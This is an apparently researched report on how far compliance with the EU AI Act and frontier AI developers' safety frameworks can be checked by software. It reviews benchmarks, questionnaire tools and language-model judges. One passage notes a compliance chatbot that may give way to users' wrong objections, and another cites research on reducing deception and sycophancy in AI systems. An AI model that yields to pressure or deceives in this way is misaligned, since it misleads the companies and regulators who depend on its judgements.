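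They first collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and labelled each with the category it applies to. They then restated the requirements as technical properties of a language model, such as robustness or resistance to cyberattacks, and grouped these under six ethical principles from the Act's preamble. Finally, they chose benchmarks for each property. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports a total of about 27 benchmarks.

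For example, Article 15 requires resilience against errors and faults. COMPL-AI tests this partly by rewording exam questions, adding spelling mistakes or switching dialect, and measuring how much the model's score changes. This tests one kind of error fairly directly, but other benchmarks are less direct tests of the duties they represent.

| What the Act requires | What COMPL-AI measures | What the score leaves out |
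|---|---|---|
| Providers ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Whether the model denies being human in 74 invented scenarios | Whether the website or app informs people before they ask |
| The provider has a policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53) | Whether the model reproduces passages from copyrighted books | Whether the provider has a policy |
| Users can interpret a high-risk system's output (Article 13) | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Whether a loan officer can understand a particular decision |

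These benchmarks measure useful things about a model, but several of the Act's duties concern what a company does or how a whole product works. For example, a company could satisfy Article 50 with a clear notice on its website even if the underlying model sometimes claimed to be human, and it could break Article 53 even if its model had memorised nothing. Guldimann and colleagues deliberately test only the model because they have no access to the rest of the system.

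They found no usable benchmark for some requirements. They argue that no adequate tools exist to explain a language model's output or to measure how good an explanation is. They also found no agreed way to measure corrigibility, which here means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results. The suite has no test for human agency and oversight because they concluded that the Act's principle imposes no technical requirement on the model itself. A good score across the suite is therefore not evidence of explainability, corrigibility, or human agency and oversight.

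INSAIT, one of the research institutes behind COMPL-AI, says that copyright and privacy are still hard to benchmark and suggests refining the regulation to support reliable tests. Clearer law would help, but the copyright duty is hard to benchmark partly because it concerns a company's policy. Replacing that duty with a limit on memorised text would change what the law requires.

### Who may set the number?

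Hart described two ways for a legislature to handle a standard too varied to spell out in advance. It can have an official body make specific rules, or it can let people judge what the standard requires and have courts correct them afterwards. The AI Act uses both, and four kinds of organisation can choose a threshold.

Providers will probably choose most of the tests themselves. The European Commission asked for accuracy standards that require providers to select and declare their own metrics and levels, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standards should set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". This is reasonable because a tool that screens for cancer needs different tests from one that sorts job applications. The provider knows its system best, but it also has the most to gain from an easy test.

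The makers of compliance tools have no legal authority to set a threshold, but their default settings may influence many companies that never change them. Guldimann and colleagues say that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, but others are less careful. According to Nachez, in *With LARA, the regulatory risk of LLMs becomes an audit artifact*, none of twelve major models passed "the compliance threshold for the GDPR and the AI Act" on a benchmark from the research foundation Aithos. Neither law contains a pass mark for language models, so someone other than the lawmakers must have chosen that threshold.

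A number set by a standards body carries more weight, because following a harmonised standard can bring a presumption of conformity. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act took this arrangement from EU product safety law. Standards remain voluntary, however. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers may interpret the legal text themselves if they forgo the presumption.

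Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the standards are written. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a complainant asked the Commission about the mix of experts on the drafting committee, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho later pressed the Commission about the organisations that draft the standards. The committee's membership matters more if it is deciding how much discrimination or error is acceptable, because that decision is political as well as technical.

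Regulators have the clearest authority. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" in some cases, such as when the standards are late or inadequate. National authorities can also reject a provider's number after the fact, and courts make the final decision.

Providers could reasonably declare the baseline and the tolerance, since these describe their own systems, and a standards body or regulator could set the floor. Paul and Nandy's formula could accommodate this without change, but nobody has yet set an official floor.

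EN 18286, on quality management, is the only harmonised standard so far. Its draft, prEN 18286, went out for public consultation on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Official Journal cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe the standard as a draft, which is now out of date.

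Providers can use EN 18286 to show that they meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standard covers areas including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A company that follows it fully could still need to decide how robust its chatbot should be.

The Commission has requested standards on ten subjects, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately. The request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first high-risk duties apply. Until those standards are available, a program can correctly report that a system met the threshold its provider declared, but it should not report that the system complies with Article 15.

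## How well do existing automated compliance checkers perform?

Most publicly available AI Act compliance checkers are online questionnaires, which never examine the AI system itself. They sort systems into the Act's risk categories but rarely check whether a company has met the resulting duties. Language models that read a provider's documentation can go further, and on one benchmark the best of them gave ratings close to those of legal experts.

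### Twelve public checkers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) searched for these tools as a software developer might, through Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. It found 45 and kept 12, dropping tools that were little used, closed to the public, purely informational or based on an early draft of the Act. The 12 include the European Commission's own checker and one on artificialintelligenceact.eu that had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

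Six of the twelve tools are branching questionnaires, in which each answer determines the next question. Two are fixed questionnaires, and two are chatbots. The remaining two analyse technical material. COMPL-AI runs benchmarks on a language model, and AI Compliance Verifier compares a model's documentation with a checklist derived from the Act.

The study examined which of 18 articles each tool covers.

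| Provision | Tools that cover it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Article 5 (banned practices) | 10 |
| Article 6 (which systems are high-risk) | 10 |
| Article 50 (transparency) | 9 |
| Article 51 (which general-purpose models pose systemic risk) | 9 |
| Article 53 (duties on makers of general-purpose models) | 7 |
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | 6 |
| Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 (risk management, data, documentation, information for users, human oversight) | 5 each |
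| Articles 12 and 15 (record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) | 4 each |
| Articles 27 and 49 (fundamental-rights assessment; registration) | 3 each |

Even these figures overstate coverage, because a tool can count as covering an article while checking very little of it. Tao and colleagues credit COMPL-AI with covering Article 14, on human oversight, although its benchmark suite has no test for it. None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of Articles 9 to 15. The five tools that do cover some of them rely on quite different information.

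| Tool | What it relies on for Articles 9 to 15 |
|---|---|
| ARQNXS, a fixed questionnaire | The user's own answers |
| EU AI Act Insight and Whisperly, the two chatbots | What the user types or uploads |
| COMPL-AI | The language model's benchmark results |
| AI Compliance Verifier | The provider's documentation |

Questionnaires understandably concentrate on classification. A bank can establish in a few answers that its system scores people's credit and that it sells or uses the system in the EU, which is nearly enough to classify it as high-risk. The Commission has also published guidance on banned practices and draft guidance on high-risk systems, which give tool designers worked examples to follow.

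Articles 9 to 15 are harder to check because the relevant facts are inside the company. Checking record-keeping requires the logs, and checking data governance requires the dataset and the tests the bank ran on it. A questionnaire could ask "Do you keep adequate logs?", but the answer would only be the user's opinion, and users who need the questionnaire probably don't know what "adequate" means in Article 12.

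### What the reports contain

Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios, each for a different branch of the Act, and entered them into the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The figures in this part of the study describe only questionnaires because the chatbots and technical tools don't produce comparable reports.

One measure was the share of hedged sentences in each report, counting any sentence that contained at least one of 213 expressions that signal doubt or a condition. The average was 65%.

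| Scenario | Category in the Act | Hedged sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Banned | 67% |
| CV screening | High-risk | 49% |
| Online shop's chatbot | Transparency duties | 68% |
| General-purpose model sold through an API | Duties on model makers | 59% |
| Email spam filter | Minimal risk | 73% |
| Model used only for research | Outside the Act | 73% |

The same kind of count gives 13% to 23% for collections of mostly scientific text, but Tao and colleagues caution that the figures aren't directly comparable. Legal advice is often conditional for good reason. For example, "If your tool profiles applicants, it is high-risk" would probably count as hedged, but it is what a recruiter needs to know.

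The spam filter scenario has almost the highest rate of hedging, even though official EU material gives spam filters as an example of minimal risk. If the hedging reflected real legal doubt, this scenario should have the lowest rate. The rate may be high because reports on harmless systems contain little apart from standard caveats. One tool's reports average just over three sentences, and more than 90% of those sentences are hedged.

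The reports also give few concrete instructions. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", only 52 contained a step that the user could take. About 85% qualify if statements of duties are counted too. One report on the online shop's chatbot, for example, includes an instruction to follow the transparency obligations in Article 50 but doesn't explain how. So users usually learn which duties apply but not what steps to take. For the bank, a useful instruction might be to have its data team store every credit score with the model version that produced it.

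Only four of the eight questionnaires produce reports that identify the user's role. Leaving out the role is a serious omission because the Act gives different duties to a system's provider and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the CV-screening scenario, the software company has to write the technical documentation, while an employer that buys the software has to monitor how it works in practice. A report that ignores roles could list duties the employer can't perform and omit ones it must.

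### The biometric question

A more confident report isn't necessarily better. TÜV Risk Navigator, one of the branching questionnaires, has the smallest share of hedged sentences of the eight (34%), but it also contains the clearest legal mistake in the study.

Article 5 bans a specific use of biometric identification, which means recognising people from features such as their faces. The ban has several conditions, and TÜV's question leaves most of them out:

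```
The Act:   real-time + remote + publicly accessible space
           + law enforcement + no exception applies   ⇒  banned

The tool:  real-time + biometric identification       ⇒  banned
```

Suppose a shop uses live cameras to recognise known shoplifters. The ban on real-time biometric identification doesn't apply to the shop, because it isn't a law-enforcement body or acting for one. The system is probably high-risk and could well break data protection law, but those are separate problems with different consequences. If the shop's manager truthfully selects "real-time biometric identification", the tool immediately classifies the system as banned. To get further, the manager has to select "none of the practices mentioned", which is false.

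A rival questionnaire from the company trail avoids this mistake simply by including the words "remote", "in public places" and "for law enforcement" in its question. TÜV's designers reduced a test with several conditions and exceptions to a single yes-or-no question, presumably to keep the form short. Legal experts found the same kind of oversimplification when ChatGPT translated the GDPR's rule on consent, though in TÜV's case people seem to have made it.

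Users can also cause errors by misunderstanding a question. Tao and colleagues saw no sign that any of the 12 tools checks whether a user's answers are complete and consistent before reaching a conclusion. A user who thinks that "biometric identification" includes unlocking a phone with a fingerprint will get the wrong result without any warning. One questionnaire includes a yes-or-no question with a double negative, which makes misunderstandings more likely.

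### One chatbot, two verdicts

A badly worded question in a questionnaire causes the same error every time, so someone can find and fix it. Chatbots are less predictable. EU AI Act Insight is a custom version of ChatGPT, so its answers depend on the underlying OpenAI model. Tao and colleagues gave it the same prompt with two different models. With GPT-4o, it wrongly classified the system as banned, but with GPT-5 it correctly classified the system as high-risk.

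The newer model gave the better answer, but a company that had saved the older model's answer might have cancelled a lawful product. The company would also have trouble showing an auditor how it reached its decision, since the same prompt no longer gives the same result.

In another conversation, the chatbot wrongly classified a system as banned, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. But the chatbot may also accept wrong objections, and a company that wants a lower risk category has an incentive to keep objecting. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

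### Are the criticisms fair?

The makers of these tools could reply that they never promised a full compliance check. TÜV's tool invites users to "Classify Your Risk According to the EU AI Act", which doesn't require examining logs. Six of the eight questionnaires also carry a disclaimer. This is a good answer to the complaint about Articles 9 to 15, but it is less convincing because so many of the tools have "compliance" or "conformity" in their names.

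It also makes classification accuracy the most important figure, and the study doesn't provide it. Tao and colleagues did not establish the correct legal answer for every output, because the answer can depend on details of the system and on exceptions, so they can't say how many of the 48 reports chose the right category. Even a rough count would have been more useful than the hedging rate, since most of the six scenarios are standard examples with fairly clear answers.

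The study's coverage figures also depend on judgement. Two researchers classified the tools and settled disagreements by discussion, but they didn't publish how often they disagreed. They selected the tools in September 2025, so some have probably changed since. Any that haven't will give users the wrong start date for high-risk duties, because the EU postponed those duties in July 2026.

The study gives good reason to doubt that a questionnaire's report is evidence of compliance. It casts much less doubt on using questionnaires to help small companies find out which parts of the Act to read, a use that Tao and colleagues recommend.

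### Can a language model judge the documents directly?

A language model could read an article of the Act alongside a provider's documentation and judge whether the system complies, without the questionnaire or the formal rules. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this task in *AIReg-Bench*.

Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the 120 excerpts used to test the models. The excerpts describe invented high-risk systems with eight different uses, including hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring, and each excerpt concerns Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15. The prompts steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and each of the others towards a particular violation.

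Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt. The models received the same excerpts, system descriptions and articles, and used the same scale. Marino and colleagues compared each model's rating with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows five of the ten models.

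| Model | Agreement | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Agreement here is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A positive bias means the model was more lenient than the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. This is impressive, given that the models had no encoded rules, special training or access to outside sources.

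For compliance, the bias column matters at least as much as agreement. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts slightly better than GPT-5 (rank correlation of 0.842 against 0.838), but its ratings were almost half a point too high. If a company treated every rating of 4 or more as a pass, GPT-4o would probably pass more documents that the experts would question. The most lenient model, o3 mini, rated 54% of excerpts above the experts' median and only 2% below it. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but made its ratings worse on all the other measures.

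### How much the experts agreed

The scores are only as reliable as the experts' ratings, and the experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one. Without them, agreement would have been 0.786.

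Three experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5 to one excerpt about risk management for a credit-scoring system. The median is 5, so a model that agreed with the first expert would have received the largest possible error. That expert may have misread the document, or the other two may have missed something. The benchmark provides no way to tell which, and there is too little case law on the Act to settle it.

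Gemini's 0.863 and the lawyers' 0.651 are different statistics, so they don't show that Gemini is better at this than lawyers. The models were also compared with a median, which smooths out individual raters' quirks, while the human figure includes them.

The excerpts may also be easier to judge than real documents. gpt-4.1-mini was told how each non-compliant system should break the law, so it usually had to include some trace of the violation in the text. A real provider has a strong incentive to leave such traces out. The experts found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but a plausible document can still be unusually candid. Compliance professionals also told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the models had to decide after reading one excerpt.

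All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably match the experts more closely, at least on excerpts where the experts agree with one another. A higher score on the other excerpts would be hard to interpret.

### Judging open-ended safety work

Some duties, such as those under Article 9, require somebody to decide whether a provider's measures against a risk are good enough, which takes more than finding a flaw in a document. No benchmark tests this directly, but there is evidence on a related skill, judging the quality of proposed safety research.

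*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two research proposals an AI safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher confidently preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five. Guessing would match the researcher's choice 50% of the time, and other researchers' scores matched it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

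Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

The models' mistakes are relevant to compliance checking. Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. A model with the same bias might overrate documentation that repeats the wording of Article 9.

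The human figure also needs qualification. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence, and to 77% in the final set of pairs with clear differences in score. The models had no such discussion, so the set-up may explain some of the gap. Given the low initial agreement, a single human expert would probably be an unreliable judge of this kind of work.

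AI systems do much better at safety research when they can measure their results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure that already have public benchmarks, such as deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could try an idea, check the score and try again, but a model that judges whether a provider's safety measures are "appropriate" gets no such feedback.

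Language models therefore seem well suited to finding a missing log or an untested dataset in a long document, but poorly suited to deciding alone whether a safety measure is adequate. Users can check a model's consistency as a judge by rewording the prompt, reordering the documents or trying a second model. If the verdict changes, the checker should return "undetermined" and send the case to a person. A model that gives consistent verdicts may still be too lenient, as o3 mini was, so someone also needs to compare a sample of its passes with the judgement of several lawyers.

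## How much of a frontier developer's safety framework can be encoded?

The AI Act is the same text for every company, but each frontier developer writes and interprets its own safety framework and can change it later. Software can check many of the promises in these frameworks about publishing and record-keeping, but few about whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What the frameworks contain

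METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and counts how many contain each of nine elements.

| Element | What the developer describes | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would make a model severely dangerous | 9 |
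| Model security | How it protects the trained model from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it prevents misuse | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would stop releasing a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How its tests bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the policy, inside or outside the company | 12 |
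| Updates | How it revises the policy | 12 |

Most of these elements form a chain. The developer sets a threshold, tests the model against it, adds safeguards if the model reaches it, and stops if the safeguards aren't good enough. A programmer could write that chain as a few if-then rules, but the terms in those rules are much harder to encode.

Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions that METR compared. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) commits the company to regular Risk Reports on its models, a public roadmap of safety goals, and governance measures such as a channel for staff to report violations. It also recommends industry-wide safeguards that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked capability levels" for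 significant ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

Many of the thresholds are defined in words. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. No program can measure either one directly, so developers rely on proxy tests.

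For these tests, OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high one doesn't prove it, so staff also consider evidence such as expert red-teaming. An executable version of such a test could return "below the threshold" or "undetermined", but never "above". Even "below" would be provisional, because OpenAI's final decision also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, evaluations of an upcoming model, Astra, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

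Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk is easy to encode but hard to fail. For the external release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold, a simplified version is:

```
IF    Google judges the remaining risk of harm acceptable
AND   ( the recommended security level is in place
        OR Google judges the security adequate
        OR Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing
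           the model's weights outweigh the risks )
THEN  the model's risk is acceptable
```

Software could check whether the recommended security level is in place. If it isn't, Google can still satisfy the rule by either of the other two routes, both of which depend on its own judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### How promises become duties

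SB 53 binds large frontier developers to their own safety frameworks. It lists the topics a framework must cover, such as how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company supplies the content. A checker therefore needs two sets of rules. One tests whether the framework covers every topic in the statute, and linked text can handle this. The other tests whether the company does what it promised, and somebody has to write these rules separately for each company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

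The programmer must also find the right document. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, although OpenAI (2026) calls the better-known Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53 in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework published in December 2025. If a checker used either company's better-known document, it could report a broken promise as a violation of the law.

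In the EU, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar effect for models that pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for severe risks on a large scale. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign must give the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. In return, they get a recognised way to show they comply with the Act.

The Code requires more precision than SB 53. Signatories must define risk tiers based on what models can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Software can check the last condition if the developer records each model's current tier. Checking whether a tier is measurable is harder. OpenAI describes its cyber thresholds as measurable, but one way for a model to reach the second tier is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and someone must define that phrase before anyone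 can test for it.

METR (2025) published a free template for these frameworks, based mainly on the Code, with standard headings, example wording and placeholders. If every developer used the same headings, software could easily place their promises on a topic such as security side by side. Each developer would still have to fill in the placeholders.

### Ten commitments in four groups

The table sorts ten commitments by what a program would need in order to check them. The commitments come from the sections on Risk Reports and governance in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. They are illustrative, and a different ten would give different counts.

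| What the check needs | Commitment | What a program would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | Publication dates |
| Public records | Describe the company's models as of a date "no more than 30 days" before publication | The two dates in the report |
| Public records | Share a revised policy "prior to or on its effective date" | The posting date, ideally from an independent web archive |
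| Internal records | Share unredacted Risk Reports with "at least 200" employees | The distribution list |
| Internal records | Disclose "the existence of each redaction" in the public version | The public and full versions side by side |
| Internal records | Give the board "quarterly updates" on reports of possible violations | Board papers |
| A number | Commission an outside compliance review on "approximately an annual basis" | Review dates, once somebody sets the longest gap allowed |
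| A number | "Promptly investigate" staff reports of violations | Case dates, once somebody sets a limit in days |
| Judgement | Publish a separate analysis on releasing a "significantly more capable" model | Whether the analysis exists, once a person decides that the model qualifies |
| Judgement | Choose outside reviewers whose incentives make them "likely to be candid" | Financial ties, which are only part of the answer |

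An outsider can check three of the ten commitments. Checking another three requires internal records, two more require both internal records and a number, and the last two rest on judgement. Fully checking the promise about redactions requires the full report, because a reader of the public version can see only the redactions that Anthropic has disclosed.

Even the public checks need care. If Anthropic published a Risk Report after only two months, a literal encoding of "every 3-6 months" would mark it as a violation, even though nobody would object to an early report. The check also needs exact dates. Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is labelled August. If there was none in between, the gap could be anywhere from about five months to almost seven, so the month labels alone can't show whether the six-month limit was met.

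These counts probably make the policy look easier to encode than it is, because all ten commitments concern procedure. The plans for safeguards are harder to encode. For example, Anthropic promises filters against weapons-related misuse that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Testing this promise requires a metric, a threshold and a set of attacks, as does testing the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

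A number doesn't always remove the need for judgement either. Anthropic can reach its threshold for AI that automates AI research in two ways, one of which involves observing or expecting "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold over a year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so effective scale would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

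A program can do that calculation, but somebody has to decide what rate to expect, how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and whether automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic (2026) clarified the threshold in April, after readers noted that the earlier wording could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress. It revised the threshold again in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

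### Three ways to make commitments assessable

Human reviewers face the same problem. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches an outside party could use to determine whether a company follows its framework, leaving aside whether the framework is good enough.

A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. This takes little work, and the public can easily match the results to the framework. But two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a company has kept a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback", because nothing specifies how much feedback is enough.

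Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can derive controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give five example controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The controls include two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threat models and a meeting after each release. Controls make it clearer what to fix, but they take substantial resources to develop and may be too rigid when new risks emerge.

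Controls are the closest of the three approaches to executable tests. A human reviewer tests a random sample of them, whereas software with access to the company's records could check many of them continuously. But all five controls could be in place and the safety case could still be wrong, because none of them directly tests its argument.

A maturity scale instead grades how well developed a process is. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1 it does little or no forecasting, at level 3 it forecasts consistently and managers use the results, and at level 5 its forecasts consistently match the accuracy of the best human forecasters. The company complies if it reaches a target level, often level 3. This approach suits complex processes and encourages improvement, but it is costly and may favour endless refinement over a simple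 one-off fix. Checking level 5 may be easier to automate than checking level 3, because software can calculate how accurate forecasts were, but a person has to judge whether they are "fully integrated" into management decisions.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that a minimal review grade the framework as written, and that more ambitious reviews grade controls. They also recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Specifying what triggers the consultation would help human reviewers and give programmers a condition to encode.

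### What it took to grade twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded how much twelve developers' frameworks promise, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

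Stelling and colleagues assess the frameworks much more strictly than METR does. METR found accountability measures in all twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues give a median of 20% for risk governance and 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Both results can be right, because METR recorded only whether a framework covers the subject at all.

The grading produced 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The explanations, which total more than 100,000 words (roughly 130 per score), are necessary because the scores depend on judgement. A framework scores 25% on a criterion it "partially" addresses and 50% on one it addresses "moderately", and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary isn't always sharp. Two researchers initially scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. The team revised them until few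 disagreements remained, so the final scores don't measure how closely independent graders would agree.

A language model could draft all of this quickly. Ordinary software could then confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the framework, which would catch any the model invented. It couldn't check whether a passage deserves a score of 25% or 50%, or whether the model missed a better passage elsewhere. A person would have to read the model's reasoning to judge either, so an automated grader that returned only scores would be of little use.

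The scores are also based only on each framework's text, so they don't reflect whether developers keep their commitments. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. A compliance checker could detect this because the missing model card is a matter of public record.

### Which version?

The 34% figure for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. A verdict that a company "complies with its framework" therefore means little without the version number.

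The same facts can comply with one version of a framework and violate another. Before July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest of those staff a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic explains that some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. If it gave the unredacted report to 300 staff with regular clearance and the minimally redacted copy to the rest, it would comply with the new version but not the old one.

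Companies can also relax a rule after breaking it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations and posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the deadline to six months. That change may well have been sensible, but a checker that applied only the new policy would not flag the late evaluations.

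OpenAI made a larger change in April 2025. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". A program could enforce that rule easily once somebody supplied the risk rating. Under the revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A checker now also needs a judgement on whether those steps were appropriate and information about the rival's model.

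xAI removed some of its thresholds before they took effect. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks but requires them to publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of a material modification. Until the new text is published, an outsider might unknowingly check a company against the old one. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version by its effective date, which would avoid this problem.

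A checker should store every version and apply the one in force at the time of the event. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, already provides part of the infrastructure. It keeps *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a separate record and marks it as defunct. Software can list every sentence that changed between two versions, but a person has to decide whether a change weakens a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

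### Does checking reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend promising to keep the board "informed" rather than to update it quarterly. A developer can hardly fail to keep the vaguer promise, whereas it could miss a quarterly update. A precise but narrow promise, such as holding a meeting after each release, is also safe, because the company keeps it even if the meeting accomplishes nothing.

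The evidence that this happens is mixed. Anthropic concluded from its 2024 lapses that it needed a more flexible policy, but also better compliance tracking. Version 3.4 of its policy loosened the rule on sharing unredacted reports but added a duty to disclose every redaction.

GovAI, an AI governance research group, analyzed the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

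Developers also face pressure to be precise. The Code of Practice requires measurable tiers, and Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for phrases such as "may consider". An automated checker could add to this pressure by reporting how many commitments it could not test. For example, an outsider's report on the ten commitments above should give verdicts on three and list the other seven as undetermined. If the checker dropped the untestable ones, a company with two precise commitments and forty vague ones could score 100% by keeping the two precise ones.

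### Do principles age better than rules?

Developers also have good reason to leave some commitments vague. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by listing the controls each would require. It now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems. Google DeepMind leaves some safeguards undecided until a model reaches a threshold, because it can't always anticipate which will be appropriate.

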